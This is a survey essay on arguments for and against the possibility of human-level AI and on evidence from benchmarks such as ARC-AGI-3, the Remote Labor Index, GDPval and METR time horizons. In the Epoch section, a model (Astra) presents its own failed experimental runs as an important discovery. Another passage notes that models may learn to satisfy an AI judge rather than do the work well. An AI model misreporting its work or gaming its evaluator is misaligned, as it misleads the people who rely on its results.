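One way to repair the proof would be to show that human behaviour is nearly arbitrary. With pen and paper, people can follow very complicated procedures, including ones that scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody could work out the rule from the results. Guerzhoy answers that the written steps are also part of the behaviour, and seeing them may make learning easier. Without those steps in the data, the task becomes unnatural, like predicting coded messages without the secret key. People also fail at this task, just as they fail to predict the replies of Turing's program at Manchester, so failing at it would not put a machine below human level.

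A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some kinds of pattern over others. Averaged over all possible patterns, no method is better than any other, but some patterns are more common in real data, and a method can do better if its bias suits them. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet, for example, had a design that suited natural images. The proof would have to show that no bias could suit human behaviour in the same way.

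Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have answered the rebuttal in print, and no repaired proof seems to exist. Guerzhoy's article has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. He does not claim to have shown that a machine can learn human behaviour from examples, so the mathematical question is still open.

In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy also challenges anyone who thinks that the mind is physical but that no physical process could efficiently produce human-level language. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with such language, so either the assumptions behind the intractability claim are false or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument counts against the claim that human-level intelligence is intractable by any route, but much less against the claim that it is intractable to learn from examples of human behaviour,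 because evolution did not learn from such examples.

### Complex systems and an unfavourable gamble

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023) reconstructs the argument that Landgrebe and Smith make in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves. But they argue that the brain is a complex system, and that no mathematical model can predict such a system well enough, because it keeps changing, draws energy from outside, depends on its context and never settles into a stable state.

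The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland accepts this case against human-level AI. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Fjelland (2024) cites one of the book's examples, the length of a pause in conversation. The right length depends on whether the speakers are at a memorial dinner or a cocktail party, on their feelings and social standing, and on whether one of them has just looked at his phone. No list of such factors seems complete. Fjelland adds that nobody can yet model even the most primitive living organism, which has more than 100,000 interacting biomolecules, let alone a brain.

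The formal core of the argument is the claim that human thought is non-ergodic. If a process X is ergodic in the relevant sense, its average over one long history equals its average over many parallel ones:

lim (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X] as T → ∞.

Throwing dice is like this. One die thrown a million times and a million dice thrown once both give an average close to 3.5. To show how the two averages can come apart, Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round a fair coin decides whether a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average multiplier is

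½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05,

so the average wealth of a large crowd of players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins one round and loses the next has 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5%.

Suppose four players start with £100 each, and each gets a different one of the four possible results of two rounds. One ends with £225, two with £90 and one with £36. Their average is £110.25, although three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about £13,150, but a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has about 52p. A few extremely lucky players hold nearly all the money, so the average is a very poor forecast of how one player will do.

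Landgrebe and Smith then turn to machine learning. A training program looks for a function f with a small average error on past examples,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where ℓ measures the error on a single example. Developers use this figure as an estimate of the error on future examples, which is justified if past and future examples come from the same distribution. If the process that generates them is non-ergodic, they argue, the future distribution will differ from the past one, and a small error in training guarantees nothing. Since human beings and their surroundings are always non-ergodic, no sample of past behaviour could ever be adequate.

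The gamble itself does not support this step. Although the players' wealth keeps drifting, the multipliers 1.5 and 0.6 continue to turn up equally often, and anyone who records them can work out both the growth of the average and the ruin of the typical player. The process is non-ergodic in wealth, yet its past is an excellent guide to its future. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the gamble is a simple case and say it does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But then their argument depends on the missing regularity, not on non-ergodicity alone. They would have to show that human life has too few recurrent patterns to learn from, and it seems to have plenty, since people greet one another, make promises and excuses, and lose their tempers in much the same ways from one year to the next.

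Another difficulty is that the lack of a guarantee does not make human-level AI impossible. People also learn from a past that differs from their future, and they have no guarantee either. Someone who moves to a country where speakers leave longer pauses will interrupt people for a while and then adjust. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the brain copes with non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They also regard the brain as physical, so on their view at least one physical system has this ability, and they need to explain why no artificial system could.

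Their reason is that nobody can model how the brain does it. Rapaport raises two objections, one of which is that they ask for too much. Human drivers are not perfectly safe and do not make exact predictions, so a self-driving car could match them without meeting either standard. He argues that all thinking relies on partial models that leave out most of the world. By the same standard, a machine would only have to judge pauses about as well as people do, and people often get them wrong.

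Rapaport's other objection is that the book conflates two senses of "cannot". Its argument needs the logical claim that there could be no mathematics adequate to complex systems, but he finds that it supports this claim with evidence that we know of none at present. The book relies on the authority of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg for the view that no mathematical revolution will provide it. Rapaport also quotes a textbook on complex systems, cited in the book, that calls such systems "algorithmic" and denies that they are incomprehensible. People also often build things they cannot fully analyse, and the book's own examples of things beyond exact modelling include steam engines and computers.

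The argument still gives a sound warning about systems that stop learning after training, and this warning may apply especially to moral judgement. As people changed their minds about a practice, a machine trained on their old verdicts would keep giving those verdicts and match people less and less well. This is a reason to keep training and testing the machine, but it does not show that the machine could never have matched human judgements.

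### What a proof would have to show

Rapaport offers the halting problem as an example of a real impossibility proof. The problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. A programmer could then write another program, D, that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts. D loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops otherwise. H would be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. The proof covers every possible program, including those nobody has thought of, because it assumes nothing about how H works.

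To rule out human-level AI, a proof that machines cannot do some task would also need evidence that people can do it. Nobody has shown that people can solve the halting problem for every program, so that proof does not rule out human-level AI. Lucas and Penrose chose a task of the right kind but did not establish that people can perform it. If the mind is physical and someone did find a human ability that no program could even approximate, this would also be a discovery about physics, because something in the brain would be doing what no computer can simulate.

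A proof that human-level AI is possible in principle but unreachable in practice would have to describe human behaviour itself mathematically, rather than an arbitrary distribution, and show that no learning method could get close to it with the data and time that people could ever have. It would also need actual quantities. Intractability results describe how the required resources grow as problems get larger, but human lives and conversations have a limited size, and a growth rate alone does not show that this size is too large. Even then, the proof would cover only learning from behaviour, and engineers might still succeed by copying the brain.

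Guerzhoy regards the difficulty of defining "human-like" precisely as a basic barrier to proving that human-level AI is impossible. The same difficulty applies to proving that it is possible. Guerzhoy thinks that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, they will probably do so before anyone formally proves that such a system could exist.

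## What tests of general intelligence show

Chen and colleagues argued in February 2026 that current LLMs already have general intelligence. They want to assess intelligence in machines the way people recognise it in one another. People judge whether a colleague has understood a question by what she says and which problems she can solve, without looking inside her head. Daily Nous quotes the principle they draw from this: "No single test is definitive, but evidence accumulates."

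Philosophers use the term "inference to the best explanation" for accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for a set of observations. If a system converses well, solves olympiad problems and reasons competently about practical matters, general intelligence would explain all of these abilities, whereas the rival explanation requires a separate trick for each.

In Erika Johnson's summary, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest, "Turing-test level", requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues hold that leading models had reached the first two tiers. They do not insist on the third because few people reach it either.

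The evidence for the lowest tier includes an experiment that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran at the University of California San Diego, using a format close to Turing's own. Each interrogator spent five minutes exchanging typed messages with a person and a program at once, then had to say which was the person. Interrogators mistook GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the person 73% of the time, so they were right only 27% of the time. Turing had predicted that interrogators would be right at most 70% of the time.

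The researchers had told the model to play a young, introverted person who used internet slang, and without that instruction it passed only about a third of the time. Quattrociocchi and colleagues object that programs can pass by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges, as the chatbot Eugene Goostman did when it posed as a thirteen-year-old boy. The effect of the persona supports their objection. But the judges had some ability to spot machines, since they correctly identified ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 77% of the time. The experiment is good evidence that the model can hold an adequate conversation, but weak evidence that it can do anything more.

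Chen and colleagues answer several familiar objections by comparing models with people and with a hypothetical alien. Models state falsehoods confidently, but people also have false memories. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. Models have no body, but Chen and colleagues argue that anyone would call an alien intelligent if it could talk to us by radio.

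The reply about chess works if intelligence means having skills, but not if it means the ability to acquire them quickly, as some test designers define it. Daniel Story, a commenter at Daily Nous, points out a different problem with the reply about bodies. He notes that Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, then dismiss tasks involving the body as an "anthropocentric bias". The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes a similar shift, from general intelligence to "AGI". If the question is whether a machine matches the human range of abilities, a requirement is not unfair merely because it is based on humans.

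### Whether good answers are evidence of intelligence

Some critics reject the inference itself. Tim Maudlin, in a comment at Daily Nous, agrees that people infer intelligence as the best explanation of behaviour, but says that such an inference has to use everything one knows. A shopper can normally tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but if she knew that many people were working on convincing imitations, she would be right to look more closely. Engineers built LLMs to produce humanlike text, so such text is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from an LLM than when it comes from a person.

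Maudlin is right that the evidence needs discounting, but how much depends on the behaviour. Imitation explains fluent small talk very well, but the solution of an unfamiliar problem much less well.

The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci would discount the evidence completely. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and LLMs as comparable black boxes. He argues that because nobody fully understands how human minds work, no other explanation of human behaviour competes with intelligence. LLM behaviour does have a competing explanation, because engineers know that LLMs work by statistically predicting text. He thinks AGI is possible in principle, but that establishing it would require behaviour that this mechanism could not fully explain.

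It is hard to see how any machine could meet that condition. Everything a computer does follows from its program and inputs, and this would be true even of a perfect emulation of a brain. The two explanations could also both be true. A full account of a chess program's arithmetic would explain every move, but "it saw the threat to its queen" might also be a true and useful explanation. And knowing that a network predicts text is not enough to work out which problems it will be able to solve. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, told Johnson that researchers lack a detailed account of how the abilities of LLMs emerged.

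Quattrociocchi and colleagues make the more modest point that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learnt to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they had never seen. Few would conclude that pigeons can reason flexibly about people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite a study of medical benchmarks in which models stayed accurate without information essential to the question, but became unreliable after minor changes to the test. A model that answers correctly without essential information must be getting the answer some other way.

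This is a strong objection to any test that resembles a model's training. Answering it requires testing how a system handles something new.

### Learning unfamiliar games

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the researcher François Chollet and Mike Knoop, designs tests of general intelligence. It counts a system as AGI only if the system can learn every skill that people can learn, and is no less efficient at learning them. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes its third benchmark, a set of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. No one tells the player the rules or the aim. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games use only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity, with no words, numbers or cultural symbols. The designers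 also tried to make every game new. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

For comparison, the foundation recruited 458 members of the public in San Francisco, who had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* sets a baseline for each level, the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A machine that needs more actions than that loses credit quadratically, as *Schema* (2026) explains. If h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the machine takes, then for a above h the score on that level is

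(h/a)².

If the baseline is 20 actions, a machine that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 200 scores 1%. A system that tries everything until something works will therefore score close to zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so time spent thinking does not lower the score. Later levels count for more, and a machine that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, which offsets a poor result elsewhere in the game.

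ARC Prize (2026) launched the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March with the statement "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." The human figure means that at least two people beat each game, not that a typical person beats them all. In the foundation's records for the 25 public games, players finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). For one game, only 2 of the 14 people who tried it finished. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48%. A score of 100% requires completing every level as efficiently as the typical successful player, which few people would manage.

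AI models did score badly at first, however. When the benchmark launched, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for Astra in the foundation's standard set-up and 99.9% in another. The foundation found that a change in the scoring rules added only about half a percentage point, so it cannot explain the rise.

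In the second set-up Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the foundation, which had expected that machines would still need more exploration than people even when they solved a game. Astra kept notes in its own shorthand on where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. But the better run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the benchmark, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

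### What the two harnesses measure

The harness is the software around a model that controls what the model remembers between moves. OpenAI examined the harness's effect after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, keeping only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew too long, the harness deleted the oldest part too. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old entries, used compaction, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

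The same gap appears with later models. ARC Prize released its annual results on 4 December, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100%, again with a harness that preserves its reasoning.

| Model | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games) | 13.3% | 38.3% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
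| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given | Faisal |

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) points out that Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". It also criticises a widely circulated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. That criticism is fair, but the title overstates the harness's role. The second harness contains no knowledge of the games, and Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kind of help, although on a different set of games, so much of the improvement must have come from the model.

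The score from the harness that preserves reasoning seems the fairer of the two to compare with human scores. If Ruth played one of these games but forgot her train of thought after every move and could keep only what she had written in a notebook, she would probably do much worse than the people in San Francisco, who kept their memories throughout. Human-level AI also means a system, which includes the software that manages a model's memory. Chollet told The Decoder that he accepts general-purpose settings if their makers did not develop them for the benchmark and any customer can use them.

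The standard harness remains useful for comparing models under identical conditions. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only notes it has chosen to keep. That may be true, but nobody has tested whether people can solve them this way.

### Training for the test

A high score means less if the developers have trained the model on very similar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks this happened, deliberately or not, with its first two benchmarks, which used puzzles made of coloured grids. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it gave the model the grids as plain numbers, but the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is the benchmark's colour code, which appeared nowhere in the instructions. The test puzzles were secret, but *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could train for them anyway. A model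 invents puzzles of the same type and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct solutions. After millions of rounds, hardly any puzzle of that type would be new to the model.

A developer could do something similar with games. The novelty rule makes this harder, and the games used for official scores are not public, but nobody can tell from a score alone how much a machine practised beforehand. Some practice would not disqualify a machine, since most of the people in San Francisco had presumably played computer games too. The question is how far its skill extends beyond the kind of task it practised.

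Results from outside the large companies are some evidence that the skill is not peculiar to one company's training. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. It used an openly available model, compressed to run on a single graphics processor without internet access. The system, which was not trained on the test games, tested guesses about a game's rules in short bursts of moves and recorded which it had confirmed or ruled out.

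Even a perfect score is limited evidence of AGI. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize says Astra's result is not proof of AGI. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the benchmark measures fluid intelligence, one specific part of AGI, and that there may never be a single test for the whole. AI performs worse on more open-ended tasks. Buntz describes an experiment in which AI agents had six days and $3,000 each to do their own research. They reviewed literature, wrote code and ran experiments capably, but kept pursuing weak hypotheses, and reviewers rejected their papers.

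### Mathematics and expert knowledge

Unsolved problems in mathematics offer a different check, because a model cannot have memorised a proof that did not exist. In their reply to the *Nature* comment, Quattrociocchi and colleagues addressed models' solutions to a few of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. They cited Terence Tao's view that models had solved these by rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques. They added that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

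Nobody can say that of the problems AI has solved since. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for decades. In September an internal OpenAI model solved the version of the Navier–Stokes problem in which an outside force acts on the fluid. The problem is whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, followed in November. Faisal credits it to Levent Alpöge working with Anthropic's model Claude.

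Tao's description may still fit, since the new proofs might also recombine known techniques, at a larger scale. But many celebrated human proofs do the same. If recombination can settle the Riemann hypothesis, then calling a proof a recombination no longer clearly distinguishes approximating intelligence from having it. These results come close to the superhuman tier that Chen and colleagues thought it unreasonable to require.

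The Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs are weaker evidence of generality. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Astra only formalised and verified the Navier–Stokes proof, which a more capable internal model had found. Abilities spread over several systems do not amount to one general system. A mathematician and a model produced the Riemann proof together, so it is also evidence of what such a pair can do.

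Astra's results vary widely between tests. The AGI Society lists its score as 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, which consists of research-level mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. Astra scored 57.2% with the help of tools on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-level academic questions. Nobody is an expert in all the exam's subjects, so that score is already higher than any individual could achieve.

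The exam also showed that models were overconfident. When it first appeared, they got most of the questions wrong and were usually confident in their wrong answers. Their stated confidence typically exceeded their accuracy by more than 70 percentage points. Chen and colleagues' reply that people make mistakes too only partly answers this. A commenter at Daily Nous observes that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, and that her errors will tend to fall there. Knowing what one does not know is itself a cognitive ability, and a test that counts only correct answers does not measure it.

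### Abilities without a result

Hendrycks and colleagues designed their definition of AGI to reveal whether a system is strong in some abilities and weak in others. On a broad task, a system can use a strong ability to compensate for a missing one, so they use the kinds of task that psychologists use to measure separate abilities in people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% overall, and GPT-5 (2025) scored just under 60%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage.

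Both models are now old, and GPT-5 in particular would be a poor guide to Astra. But the second harness's success illustrates the compensation that worries Hendrycks and colleagues. Summaries of earlier moves substitute adequately for memory in a game that takes a person twenty minutes, but they might not be enough for a colleague who has to remember what a client said five months earlier.

After the heads of two companies announced that AGI had arrived, the AGI Society reviewed the tests that researchers have proposed and found "no generally accepted empirical test for AGI". Astra had results in reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but nobody had evaluated it directly on other proposed dimensions. The AGI Society could cite only earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine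 to create something its designers cannot account for, a requirement much like Vannacci's.

Some older proposed tests require a machine to have a body. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested the coffee test, in which a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Chen and colleagues would say that this has little to do with intelligence, but finding the cups in a stranger's kitchen seems to be partly a cognitive task, and one that most adults manage without thinking. None of the benchmarks on which the Society reports a score for Astra was designed to measure moral judgement, which is arguably also part of the range of human abilities.

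Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply to Chen and colleagues, also has a test on the Society's list. He and Miles Brundage chose ten very different tasks and said that success in eight would be strong evidence of generality. So Marcus thinks that behaviour can be good evidence of general intelligence, but that the behaviour so far has been too narrow, which more results could change.

Some researchers would rather not measure intelligence on a single scale. CHIA, a research centre at Cambridge, describes an article in *Science* that proposes asking whether a system has the right profile of strengths and weaknesses for a particular role. This would be more useful to someone deciding whether to use the system, but it doesn't answer the sceptics' claim, which is about the whole range of human abilities.

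### What remains of the claim

Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that success on benchmarks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence. Saying that there is no evidence is a much stronger claim, and probability theory shows why it is hard to maintain. Let H be the hypothesis that a system is human-level. Before a test, a reasonable person's confidence in H has to equal the average of what it would be after a pass and after a fail, weighted by the chance of each:

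P(H) = P(H | pass) · P(pass) + P(H | fail) · P(fail).

When AI systems were failing ARC Prize's games, the organization wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Anyone who took those failures as evidence against human-level AI has to take Astra's success as some evidence for it.

It may not be much. Suppose a sceptic gave Astra a 10% chance of being human-level before the test, and was sure that a human-level system would pass. If she thought a lesser system had an even chance of passing, her confidence should rise to

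0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 18%.

If an evaluator suspected that practice on similar games would let a lesser system pass nine times out of ten, a pass should raise her estimate that the tested system has general intelligence only to 11%. Most of the disagreement over contamination and harnesses is about how easily a lesser system could have passed.

A sceptic can therefore no longer say there is no evidence, unless she agrees with Vannacci or Feser that behaviour of this kind could never count. She can still say that nobody has shown any single system to match people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. The results so far are strongest where a problem is self-contained and a computer can check the answer, and much weaker for long-term memory, open-ended research and the physical world. By Chen and colleagues' standard, the evidence for human-level AI was already good in February and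 is better now. By Hendrycks and colleagues' standard, one missing ability is enough to disqualify a system. OpenAI's definition depends on how well machines do economically valuable work, and a puzzle score is at best indirect evidence of that.

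## Performance at real work and expert opinion

On 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman closed OpenAI's press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Four days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". Brockman advertised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, but neither man named a test a system must pass to count as AGI.

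Both had been more specific earlier in the year. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, reports that Brockman expected AI to manage, within a couple of years, almost any intellectual task people do on a computer, though its abilities would still be uneven. Huang had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, but he meant an agent that could create an app briefly worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* notes that he has a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, according to Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*.

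The term AGI once had legal consequences for OpenAI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes an October 2025 agreement under which Microsoft kept certain rights until OpenAI reached AGI, and a panel of independent experts would verify any announcement that it had. By September 2026, Brockman was telling reporters that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). OpenAI's Charter still contains an economic definition of AGI, which researchers can try to test.

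### Freelance projects

The most direct evidence comes from paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that the professionals' work took over 6,000 hours and was worth more than $140,000. The median project took 11.5 hours, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

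An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself, receives the client's brief and files and must deliver the finished product. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the set-up for the July 2026 tests, which gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, relays the scores that Anthropic published in November.

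| Model | Automation rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at the index's release, October 2025 | 2.5% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | Center for AI Safety |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | Center for AI Safety |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | Hinchcliffe |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | Hinchcliffe |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Hinchcliffe |

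Astra, the model behind the September claims, therefore fell short on about four projects in five, all of them work that people do at a computer. Even Fable 5.2 fails more often than it succeeds. But the best score has doubled roughly every three months. That pace cannot last, because two more doublings would take the score past 100%, but the original 2.5% is now badly out of date as evidence that AI cannot do real work.

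The reference is one professional's work, and a second professional presumably wouldn't always match it either. So human-level performance on this index must be somewhat below 100%, though probably well above 41%.

In one failed project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that was supposed to underlie it was a crude, untextured mass. The Center for AI Safety tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which it had adjusted to agree with them on earlier models. The AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the human figure. Detecting a flaw like the one in the bathroom project requires opening the 3D file and inspecting it, and AI agents are still weak at operating such software. Scores that AI judges give to complex work are therefore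 somewhat suspect.

### Office tasks

Models score much higher on GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, set by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Other professionals compare a model's answer with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the expert in 70.9% of comparisons. The same model scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index.

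Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. A typical GDPval task asks for a single document, spreadsheet or presentation and supplies the material needed to make it, while a freelance project may require several kinds of file and specialised software. In *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) review both tests and a third, APEX-Agents. They expect AI that does better on these tests to be more useful in practice, but they find the tasks so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean AI could take over whole professions.

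OpenAI gave no GDPval result for Astra, although GDPval is its own measure of economically valuable work. The launch results listed in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) cover mathematics, coding, engineering design, cybersecurity and the use of ordinary software. On part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra completed 72.6% of tasks in about 40 minutes each, while its predecessor completed 65.7% in about 75 minutes each. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which covers business workflows that run across several applications. Without a human score, these figures are better for comparing models with each other than with office workers.

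The choice of occupations matters too. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval and another broad benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, for choosing fields by their share of the economy or from a standard list of occupations. Their own test, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading, where they expect the best models to matter most. That is a sensible way to track what the best models can do, but the broad selection is the right one for judging the September claims, because OpenAI's definition refers to most economically valuable work. A model could score very well on GDPx without coming close to meeting that definition.

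METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures something different, the length of the tasks that a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where p(t) is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time t, and b controls how steeply the chance falls. The number h is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is ten hours and b is 1, the model completes about 91% of one-hour tasks and 9% of hundred-hour tasks. In 2025 METR found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at around 50 minutes. By February 2026 its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was above ten hours, with a very wide margin of error because few of its tasks were long enough to defeat the model.

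A time horizon applies to the kind of task on which METR measured it, so a ten-hour horizon does not imply that a model can do a day's work of any kind. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long the professional had taken, the models' success rate did not fall as the time rose. Current models can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

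### From checkable tasks to open-ended ones

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its staff's work and marked the results by the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, met 65% of the criteria on average, but that Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgement.

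In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models. A program that checked only whether the experiment ran and the percentages were correct would have passed this work, though a colleague would have asked why so many answers were missing.

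A later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others, and none met the employee standard. However, the test is somewhat biased against AI. Epoch removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers keep removing the tasks that AI has mastered, AI will always appear to fail at the tasks that remain.

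Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and its performance on open-ended ones. In training, developers can directly reward correct answers only where software can check them, which would help explain the gap. No software can check whether a research question was worth asking or whether a client will find an advertisement trustworthy. For such work, developers have to rely on slow human ratings or on an AI judge, and a model may learn to satisfy the judge instead of doing the work well. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore weaker evidence that AI can do a marketing manager's job than the proof's difficulty would suggest.

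The freelance results suggest that a good deal of skill carries over from one kind of task to the other. Scores on those projects have risen very fast, even though evaluators have to judge the work by eye.

Forecasting is an intermediate case because forecasters can't look up the answer and must judge which evidence matters, but events eventually settle who was right. The platform Metaculus compared teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, compared with 20 points in spring 2025. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, a 20-point gap on a yes-or-no question means that the better forecaster gave what actually happened about 1.22 times the probability that the other did.

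The human baseline is unusually strong, because professionals forecast much better than ordinary people and a team's combined forecast is usually better than those of its individual members. The result shows that machines can match experts at one kind of judgement under uncertainty. But the machines were given precisely stated questions, and choosing and stating the questions is often the hard part of an analyst's job.

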